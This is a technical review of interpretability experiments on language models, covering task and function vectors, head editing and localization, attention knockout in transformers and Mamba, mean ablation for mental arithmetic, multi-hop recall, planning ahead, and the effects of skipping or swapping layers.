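Adding a vector can change which task the model performs, as well as which fact it states. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" by inferring the task from the examples, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the residual vector at the last arrow contains the task by itself.

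They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy word, "Plum", and saved the vector at the last arrow after some middle layer as the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the vector at the arrow with the task vector. The later layers had the new word and the task vector but no examples to attend to. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this method kept about 80 to 90% of normal accuracy, while the models without examples or a task vector reached 10 to 20%. It worked best at a similar intermediate layer in every model, although the models had between 28 and 60 layers.

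Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two tasks with letters, its output matched the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the task vector and largely ignores the examples by that stage. The results show that later layers seldom recover the original task from the examples when the vector conflicts with it, but those layers might still use the examples if the vector were missing or unclear.

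Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for one task. Then they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, so that it couldn't infer the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average:

```
effect(head)    = P(right answer, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled examples)
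function vector = sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects
```

They averaged the effects over tasks, so the same heads serve for every task, but each task has its own function vector. The number of heads was 10 out of 448 in GPT-J, 20 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 out of 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version. To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the network:

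| Model | Layer where they added the vector | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are averages over six tasks, such as finding antonyms and naming capitals, and include only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

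Accuracy fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the function vector in late layers. The vector therefore seems to start a computation that needs the remaining layers, because simply raising the logits of suitable answers should work in late layers too. They also built substitute vectors that reproduced the logit lens scores of each function vector's 100 top words, and the substitutes' lower accuracy supports the same interpretation. For antonyms, the substitute's accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, where the top words were themselves capitals, it was 58.1%, compared with 83.2%.

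### What later studies changed

Several studies confirm that extracted task vectors work best in the middle layers. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), accuracy rose and then fell with depth, peaking near the layer where vectors for the same task were most alike and vectors for different tasks were furthest apart. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also found the strongest effects in middle layers.

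But vectors that are trained directly, instead of taken from a run, can act at other depths. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained such vectors and found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, those inserted in early layers changed the model's intermediate predictions only after several more layers, while those inserted late changed them immediately. The switch came between layers 18 and 20 of 32. So the depth at which a vector controls the task depends partly on the vector, and early and late vectors seem to work in different ways.

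Function vectors and task vectors are widely useful, but the token position they are extracted from matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) repeated the search for heads at different tokens of the prompt and found that both kinds of vector tended to work only when extracted at the colons just before an answer. It couldn't get function vectors to work at all in Gemma 3 models without examples.

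The choice of heads also depends on how the prompt conveys the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared prompts containing examples with prompts containing written instructions and found partly different heads for each. Heads selected using instructions were fairly useful for tasks given by examples, but heads selected using examples were less useful for tasks given by instructions. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to induce a task even when the model has other ways of identifying the task from the prompt.

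Todd and colleagues make a function vector by adding up the outputs of heads from several layers and inserting the total at a single layer, so the vector isn't a copy of something the model keeps in one place. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises this method for weighting all heads equally and for sometimes delivering a later head's output to an earlier layer, which never happens in a normal run. It instead builds a separate weighted vector for each layer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like a single representative example that combines those in the prompt. On that view, the vector summarises information that also remains at the earlier positions.

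### When random heads work just as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether controlling a behavior by editing part of a model shows that the behavior is located there. They started from an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to 16 attention heads. Probes select the heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the method worked much better on these 16 than on random sets of 16, so truthfulness appeared to be located in the selected heads.

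Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimized on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model, but so did editing many of the random sets that had failed before. When they edited one random head at a time, 5 of the 24 they tried matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five had scored highly on the probes.

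Their edits are less local than the phrase "one head" suggests. Each adds the following to the stream:

```
change = ( a · o ) × W_O b
```

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Training restricts b to the chosen head but leaves a unrestricted, so the edit writes through one head while its strength can depend on all 32. This weakens the claim that a single head suffices. The comparison between selected and random heads still holds, because a was unrestricted for every set. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection with how the model scores given answers.

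Changing a behaviour by editing weights or adding a vector at one place shows that a change there is sufficient to alter the behaviour, given the rest of the model. This is weaker than the sufficiency test for a single locus, which keeps the model's own activation at that locus and corrupts the others. An edit inserts new content that can override information held elsewhere, so its success doesn't show that the edited place held the information before, let alone that it was the only place that did.

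A failed edit does not show that a location is irrelevant. The random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment looked unimportant until they received better edits. Failure is more informative when the same vector works elsewhere. Function vectors, for example, work in earlier layers but fail in late ones, which suggests that they need further processing. Wang and Veitch also point out that changing unrelated heads can alter a model's answers, which makes it difficult to monitor the model's truthfulness by watching only a few heads.

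## Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout removes a connection between positions by blocking attention, unlike editing, which adds content to the network. Only attention moves information between positions, so if the model stops predicting "Paris" when the last position can no longer attend to "France", the prediction depended on that connection. The method shows where information travels, whereas causal tracing looks for the activations that hold it.

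### How a knockout works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, developed the method to study how a model recalls facts. To stop position p from attending to position q, they change the score for the match between p's query and q's key in every head of a layer, before softmax turns the scores into weights:

```
score(p, q)  = −∞      so that    weight(p, q) = 0

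effect       = ( P(answer, blocked) − P(answer, normal) ) / P(answer, normal)
```

Researchers block attention between positions in several neighbouring layers at once, then repeat the test on other groups of layers throughout the network. Blocking it in a single layer can have little effect if neighbouring layers transfer the same information.

The remaining weights still sum to one, so a knockout also strengthens the connections it leaves in place. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.1 to the rest. Blocking the subject raises the other two weights to 0.86 and 0.14. Part of the damage could come from this reweighting rather than from the missing information.

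A knockout that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the information may have left position q in an earlier layer or may reach position p through a third token. Geva and colleagues block attention across a range of layers, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

### The relation arrives before the subject

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 queries each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model answered correctly. They blocked attention from the last position in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J.

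Blocking attention to the subject tokens, "Beats Music", lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to all the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by at most 35 to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject came first or later in the sentence.

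Almost all the information from the subject reached the last position through the subject's last token. When the last position could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject, the model usually still predicted the answer. When it could attend only to a different subject token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%.

Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary to find out what it holds by then, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

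The answer seldom ranked high in the subject's vector. At the moment of transfer, its average rank there was about 1,000th, but it ranked first in the attention output that reached the last position. The heads therefore seem to select one fact out of many. For 68.2% of queries, the answer ranked first in the attention output of at least one layer, and blocking the subject tokens reduced this to 30.2%. These ranks come from a logit-lens readout, which can miss an answer stored in other coordinates, so the low rank is weak evidence that the subject's vector lacked the answer.

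The role of early MLPs varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token.

### Models without attention

Mamba is a language model architecture that replaces attention with a running state. Each layer updates its state at every token, and the state carries information to later tokens. Like a transformer, Mamba has a residual stream to which every layer adds, so it can be used to test whether these routes depend on attention.

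The influence of one token on another within a Mamba layer can still be written as a matrix entry. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set such entries to zero and compared the results with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all their models knew. Blocking the subject's influence did the most damage in the later middle layers of every model. They found the same in Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformer families.

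GPT-2 depended on information from the relation in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it only in late layers. The order that Geva and colleagues described, in which information from the relation arrives first, therefore does not hold for language models in general, although the late transfer from the subject may.

One result is a reason to be cautious about the method. In the first version of Mamba, blocking the last token's influence on itself over the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this. It's difficult to see how removing information could have this effect, so the knockout probably put the model into a state that ordinary text doesn't produce.

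The width of the window also affects the results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models. When Endy and colleagues used narrower windows, these models' results looked more like those of the larger ones.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched a 48-layer Mamba model for individual layers involved in indirect object identification in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. Each prompt names three people and then has two of them give something to an unnamed person, so the model must answer with the third name.

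Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first cut off useful communication between tokens by giving the token-mixing parts of every layer values from a prompt with a different answer. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first restored.

Layer 39 also wrote the information that mattered almost entirely to the last position. In a reduced version of the model, removing everything the layer sent onwards from other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Replacing one name's average vector with another's inside this layer made the model switch to the new name more than 95% of the time.

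Layer 39 is unusually close to a single place where the answer reaches the last position, but it is better described as the last bottleneck in a series of transfers between positions. Layer 15 was also in every restored set, and the vector for a name's second mention differed from the vector for its first in ways that require tokens to have exchanged information earlier.

### Attention to the first token

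Blocking attention to the first token of a text damages a transformer's predictions even when that token is irrelevant to the answer. This affects Geva and colleagues' results, because the subject or the relation often includes the first token. When they didn't block attention to that token, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks stayed in the same layers, so their locations are more reliable than their sizes.

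Many heads place most of their weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. Blocking this token may do damage because a head can place its weight there when it has no relevant information to move from other positions. If such a head gives 0.95 to the first token and 0.05 to everything else, blocking the first token multiplies the other weights by 20, and the head writes far more irrelevant content. Mamba has no softmax that forces weights to sum to one, and Endy and colleagues found no comparable dependence on the first token there. Knockout experiments in a transformer should therefore leave attention to the first token unblocked.

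### How long tokens can do without each other

A knockout tests one connection in an otherwise intact model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) instead removed almost all communication between tokens to see how much of it a model needs for mental arithmetic. The model must answer problems such as "42 + 20 - 15 =" immediately, without writing out any steps.

When calculating with three numbers, Llama-3-8B might add 42 and 20 at the token "20" and finish later, or it might bring all three numbers to the last position and do the whole calculation there. Distinguishing these possibilities required preventing each position from receiving information about the other tokens in the early layers. Simply masking attention failed completely, because the model also uses attention in those layers to give each position information about the kind of text it is in.

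Their solution, context-aware mean ablation, replaces each vector with an average over prompts that have the same token at that position:

```
h_new(15, t) = average of h(15, t) over prompts x' of the same task with x'(t) = x(t)
```

h(15, t) is the vector at position t as it enters layer 15, counting layers from 0. For the token "20", the average covers prompts such as "7 + 20 - 3 =" and "88 + 20 - 41 =". This average still reflects that 20 is the second number in a three-term sum, but it contains no information about the 42 in the actual prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues call the layers before this replacement the waiting stage.

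For the remaining layers they used attention-based peeking, which gives each position a list of positions it may attend to and masks the rest. The lists always include the first token, because accuracy collapsed without it. The reduced model has three stages:

| Layers | Last position | Every other position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | Averaged vector | Averaged vector |
| 15–16 | Attends to all tokens | Attends to itself and the first token |
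| 17–31 | Attends to itself and the first token | Attends to itself and the first token |

The paper gives the length of the waiting stage as 15 layers in its account of the experiment, with a collapse at 16, but as 14 layers in a summary sentence. Fifteen is correct by the paper's definitions, since the waiting stage covers layers 0 to 14 and the transfer starts in layer 15.

Mamidanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as the reduced model's accuracy on prompts that the full model answers correctly. On A+B+C it was 0.995. In the reduced model, only the last position receives numbers from other positions, so the whole sum must be computed there, from layer 15 onwards. With the logit lens, the right answer emerged at around layer 24 in both models, which suggests that the reduced model isn't solving the problem in a new way.

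This agrees with the weekday experiments in Llama-3.1-8B, where the number of days reached the last position by layer 15 and an MLP at that position combined the inputs a few layers later.

The transfer needs only a few heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16, and the reduced model still scored 95.5% on A+B+C. Of the remaining five, three attended to the first, second and third number respectively. Repeating the removal in the full model left mostly the same heads.

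They also ran an ordinary knockout on the full model, blocking the last position's attention to everything except the first token, one layer at a time. Blocking it at layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it at layer 16 caused one on all but two. So these layers, which were sufficient in the reduced model, are also necessary in the full one.

Blocking layer 13 also hurt A−B+C and A−B−C, although the reduced model scores 0.995 on A−B−C without any specific information passing through that layer. Mamidanna and colleagues do not explain this difference. Perhaps the knockout also removes general information about the task, which their averages keep.

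### Where the reduced model fails

Mamidanna and colleagues found the three stages on A+B+C in Llama-3-8B and then applied them unchanged to other problems and to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Llama-3-8B, full accuracy | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, full accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
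| A−B+C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A−B−C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A+B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

For A−B+C in Llama-3-8B, they suggest that the full model, which is right only 30% of the time, has no consistent method to reproduce. This may be true, but low accuracy doesn't always prevent a reduced model from reproducing the full model's correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B gets only about half of the A−B problems right, and the reduced model reproduces 89% of those correct answers.

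The reduced model fails more clearly on multiplication. Llama-3.1-8B solves 74% of the problems, but the reduced model gets half of those wrong, so the full model must be using some earlier exchange between tokens or a longer transfer. The reduced model also does worse at adding two numbers than at adding three. The prompt format may be responsible, because faithfulness in Llama-3-8B was 1.000 when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is".

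The reduced model fails almost completely when the same sums appear in a story or a program. The full model was almost always right on prompts such as "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", but the reduced model's faithfulness was 0.005. It was 0.001 for addition in a short Python program. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs components for understanding language or code to handle such prompts.

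However, the averages should preserve the wording, since only the numbers vary between the prompts. The missing part is more likely to be either information about the specific numbers, perhaps carried at the words between them and the end of the prompt, or a transfer in layers other than 15 and 16. The finding that all the computation happens at the last position therefore applies to bare arithmetic and simple verbal versions of it.

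The results are less clear-cut in other models. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the transfer could be delayed for nine layers but then took seven or eight, and faithfulness on two-number problems ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. The method also requires each number to be a single token, which excludes models such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

### Questions with a hidden middle step

Factual questions can also require an intermediate result. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where each step happens in six Llama and Pythia models. They discarded questions that a model could still answer without a part such as "Imagine" or "the performer of", since the model might be guessing from a simple association.

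A readout called Patchscopes inserts a residual vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents. At the last token of "Imagine", it produced "John Lennon", or the equivalent in other questions, for 46 to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the name first became readable there at layer 9 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last position around layer 13 or 14.

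Biran and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. They also used two readouts at the last position. At least one of the three tests detected a transfer in 78 to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in middle layers. They conclude that the early layers find Lennon at "Imagine", the middle layers pass the result to the last position, and later layers find his wife there.

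The evidence for the first step is weaker than the evidence for the transfer. Patchscopes runs the vector through the model's own layers again, and those layers might themselves turn "the performer of Imagine" into "John Lennon". A knockout shows that the last position depends on information from "Imagine", but not whether that information is Lennon's name or the song's.

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly about each fact separately. They suspected that the model identified Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contained the second fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into the same position at an earlier layer, so that more layers could process it. This corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

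That percentage counts a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer works. A 32-layer model has several hundred combinations, so some successes could be luck. The readouts also give only moderate support. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared later for wrong answers (layer 11.9 on average) than for right ones (layer 8.9), but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

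### Why both findings may hold

The experiments by Biran and colleagues and by Mamidanna and colleagues don't directly conflict, though Mamidanna and colleagues describe their result as contradicting the other because arithmetic showed no sign of an intermediate result at an earlier token. The reduced model shows that Llama-3-8B can add three numbers without computing A+B at the token B, but the full model might still compute a redundant copy there. Biran and colleagues show that an intermediate name is readable at an earlier token, but not that the model would fail if it had to find the name at the last position.

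The tasks also differ in what the earlier token is likely to contain regardless of the question. Geva and colleagues found that early layers add many facts about a subject at its last token. If the model adds Lennon at "Imagine", the first step is complete before the question requires it. Adding 42 and 20 is a calculation on two inputs, and the sum does little to help the model predict the minus sign after "20", whereas text after "Imagine" often mentions Lennon. A possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that an earlier position holds an intermediate result when that result helps the model predict the token right after that position.

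### Preparation or by-product

A model can hold information about a later word well before writing it, as with the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, whatever best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones.

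Both are products of training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Because later positions attend to earlier ones, an error at position 50 also changes how the model computes the vectors at positions 1 to 49. This is the only pressure in training that rewards preparation, and Wu and colleagues removed it:

```
ordinary training:  the computation at position i is adjusted for errors at i, i+1, i+2, ...
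myopic training:    the computation at position i is adjusted for errors at i only

myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model
```

A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions and use the information there, but it isn't trained to compute anything at those positions to help predictions at later ones. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small.

They first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each step n the model receives a random number x(n) and a switch z(n), which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output:

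```
y(n) = sin(10·x(n−1)) + sin(10·x(n−2)) + ... + sin(10·x(n−10))    if z(n) = 1
y(n) = x(n)                                                       if z(n) = 0
```

The sine of the current number never helps with the current output. But computing one sine at each position and adding ten of them later is much easier for a two-layer transformer than computing all ten at once. The last column gives the chance that none of the next ten steps needs a particular sine, which is (1−p) to the power of 10:

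| p | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training | Chance that a sine is never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

Wu and colleagues divide each loss by p so that the rows are comparable. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26, and the myopic models did little or no better. In the ordinary models, probes detected the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second, as expected if each position computes its own sine for later positions to use. This happened even when nine out of ten of these values would never be needed.

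On natural language, by contrast, GPT-2's myopia gap was small, which favours breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible in Pythia 2.8B. A small gap shows that a model could do about as well without preparing anything, but it doesn't rule out that a particular trained model does prepare. Both models are far smaller than current ones, so the gap's growth with model size is probably the more relevant finding.

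Later evidence suggests that the type of task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's intermediate vectors into short codes and measured how much information these carried about later tokens. The codes were informative mainly about the next few tokens when the text came from an artificial grammar, but they were also informative about much later tokens in a path-finding task where it helps to work backwards from the goal. This was true of models trained in the usual way and of models trained to predict several tokens at once.

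The codes measure what information a position carries about later tokens, so they can't distinguish a breadcrumb from deliberate preparation. The path-finding result is more suggestive of deliberate preparation because the early steps are hard to choose without working out the later ones. But that also makes the later steps useful for predicting the next token, so they count as breadcrumbs under Wu and colleagues' definition.

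## Skipping whole layers

Skipping a layer removes more than an attention knockout does. It removes everything the layer's attention heads and MLP would have added to the residual stream, usually at every position. The next layer then receives the skipped layer's input unchanged. If the model still predicts "Paris" without layer 20, that layer wasn't necessary for the prediction.

### What a skip or a swap changes

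Suppose h is the stream entering two neighbouring layers, and f1 and f2 are what the layers add to it for a given input:

```
normal:          h + f1(h) + f2( h + f1(h) )
first skipped:   h + f2(h)
swapped:         h + f2(h) + f1( h + f2(h) )
```

Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, while skipping a layer tests whether the model depends on it at all. If neither layer's output depends on the other's, swapping them changes nothing, but skipping the first still removes its output, f1(h). If the second layer depends on the first layer's output, both swapping them and skipping the first do damage.

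Skipping a layer, unlike applying a lens, keeps the later layers running, so it measures the total effect of the missing layer. The two methods can therefore give different results. For example, a layer that moves information about the subject of a question to the last position might not change the lens's top token, but the model could get the answer wrong without that layer.

### How much of the prediction survives

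Belrose and colleagues reported a simple version of this test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Earlier researchers had found the same in ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers also add to a running total, but not in networks without this additive design.

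Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. Both this version and the 2025 revision report that the models keep 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy without further training. The revision adds more models and a test in which some layers run twice.

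Accuracy here is the share of positions where the altered model ranks the same token first as the intact model, whether or not that token is correct. The range can't include the first layer, because removing or moving it ruined the predictions, and the models spread probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than skipping.

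Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off activations and so probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers are also smaller. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has a similar number in 24, so skipping one layer removes about twice as much of the Pythia model. This makes it hard to compare the importance of a layer between models.

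To find out why swaps do so little damage, researchers compared each displaced MLP's output with its own normal output and with that of its neighbours. In the second half of both GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, a displaced MLP's output stayed much the same and had little in common with its neighbours' output. Each of these MLPs therefore adds something different, and their order hardly matters.

When a layer before the midpoint was skipped, the next layer's MLP produced an output closer to the skipped layer's normal output than to its own. The MLP seems to have responded to the current state of the stream and performed part of the skipped layer's computation. Attention was less consistent. The outputs of late attention layers were increasingly similar in GPT-2 XL but nearly unrelated in Pythia 1.4B.

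### Four proposed stages

Because models tolerate changes to their middle layers much better than changes to their first and last layers, Lad and colleagues propose that inference has four stages. In the first, which they call detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens, such as the pieces of a word or a first and last name, into larger units. Attention heads in these layers put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than later heads do. The first layer seems to work as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, where attention and MLPs run in parallel, the first MLP receives only the current token.

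The next stage, feature engineering, lasts until about halfway through the network. These layers add information about meaning and context, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. A probe that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences grows more accurate through this stage and is most accurate around the middle of the network.

In the third stage, prediction ensembling, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token. "Prediction neurons" become common here, and each has output weights that raise the logits of a particular set of tokens. Lad and colleagues compare the process to a vote in which losing one voter seldom changes the result.

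The last stage is residual sharpening. In the final few layers, "suppression neurons", whose output weights lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. MLPs also write their largest outputs in these layers. In the revised paper, running a block of five layers twice made predictions more confident when the block came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers at around 80 to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark results.

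The boundary between the second and third stages depends heavily on the logit lens, which decodes middle layers poorly, so some of the apparent change at the midpoint could be a change in how information is encoded. The neuron counts are based on weights, which show which tokens a neuron can promote or suppress but not how much it contributes to an actual prediction. Lad and colleagues also say that the boundaries are approximate, stages can overlap within a layer, and individual tokens may not follow the general pattern.

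"Sharpening" may be the wrong name for the last stage. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models completing short stories about families. The readout's confidence about the family relation rose from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, then fell in the final layers of almost all the models. The conference version of the earlier paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the stage "residual calibration", which allows for changes in either direction.

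### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Skipping a layer can change the output directly or change what later layers write. Csordás and colleagues measured both effects, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. As mentioned earlier, the relative size of this model's layer contributions drops around the middle, and the drop is sharpest for attention.

Layers' contributions would shrink somewhat relative to the stream even if every layer added a vector of the same length. Suppose the stream starts at zero and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The stream has length 2 after four layers and length 8 after 64, so a new contribution falls from half the stream's length to an eighth. This decline is gradual and wouldn't produce a sharp drop in the middle of the network.

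They also measured whether each layer's contribution points the same way as the stream it adds to:

```
cosine(l) = ( a(l) + m(l) ) · h(l) / ( |a(l) + m(l)| × |h(l)| )
```

The vertical bars stand for a vector's length. A positive cosine suggests that the layer strengthens what the stream already contains, a negative cosine suggests that it removes something, and a cosine near zero suggests that it writes something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, and then mostly negative until the middle of the network. It switched abruptly to positive there, at about the depth where the contributions shrink.

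The cosine can't fully separate these cases. If the stream is (4, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71, although the layer has also written something new in the second number. Csordás and colleagues mention this problem and rely more on their interventions. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and measured how much the contribution c of each later layer l changed:

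```
c(l)         = h(l+1) − h(l)
effect(s, l) = | c(l) normally − c(l) with layer s skipped | / | c(l) normally |
```

An effect of 0 means that skipping layer s did not change layer l's contribution. An effect of 1 means that the change was as long as the contribution itself.

Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the output probabilities about as much. The late layers must influence the current prediction mostly through what they add directly to the final vector, so their direct and total effects should be fairly close on these prompts.

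In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to and including a chosen position in the text, then measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. They conclude that these layers don't compute results that later tokens reuse.

The architecture explains part of this difference. Layer 70's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the ten layers above it. But a layer just past the middle has nearly forty layers above it, so its weak effect on later tokens needs another explanation. The one Csordás and colleagues offer is plausible.

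Most of these results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The results also include the maximum effect over all tokens and prompts for each pair of layers, because a late layer might be important only in rare cases. Using the maximum makes low values more convincing, since even the most affected token changed little, but it makes high values less convincing, since one unusual token can produce them. The evidence that late layers hardly affect one another is therefore stronger than the evidence that they matter as much as early layers for the output. With only ten prompts, the experiments could also have missed rare cases in which a late layer is important.

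The 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, but the contrast between early and late layers was weaker in Qwen 3. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, late layers also had little influence on future tokens, but the early layers seemed to work independently of each other too. The model began to combine information from earlier positions only around layer 40.

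### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a problem has several steps and each needs the previous result, a model that answers without writing anything down has to carry out the steps in successive layers. Harder problems should then need deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", where e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later positions:

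```
depth score = ( 1×e(1) + 2×e(2) + ... + L×e(L) ) / ( e(1) + e(2) + ... + e(L) )
```

The score rises when deeper layers matter more. It didn't rise with the difficulty of problems in the MATH dataset or with the number of steps in factual questions from MQuAKE. Each level of difficulty had 20 examples.

They also replaced the residual vector of one token at a time with an average vector, to see how many layers into the network that token still mattered. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, even tokens that belonged to later steps of the calculation. They conclude that the models use the same amount of depth for easy and hard problems. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear.

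Curth and colleagues reach a partly different conclusion. In their task, a story might state that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, and then end "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to combine between 2 and 10 such relations and answer with a single token, here "daughter". They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories for each number of relations.

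In the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer began to rise in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length.

A later rise could occur without more steps of reasoning. If each layer adds less evidence for the answer when the story is long, the answer will become readable at a later layer even though the same layers perform the same computation. The smaller models are some evidence against this explanation, because their accuracy also varied with length while the starting layer stayed the same.

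Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and patched the original vectors back in, usually with 30 stories for each setting. In longer stories, information about the changed relation left its token at earlier layers. It also began to reach the last token earlier, but this second result disappeared in stories with a wider range of relations. These results support the idea that the model uses depth flexibly, but not necessarily that it uses later layers for harder problems, because information can start moving earlier without continuing into deeper layers.

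| | Csordás and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics problems and factual questions with several steps | Family stories with 2 to 10 relations |
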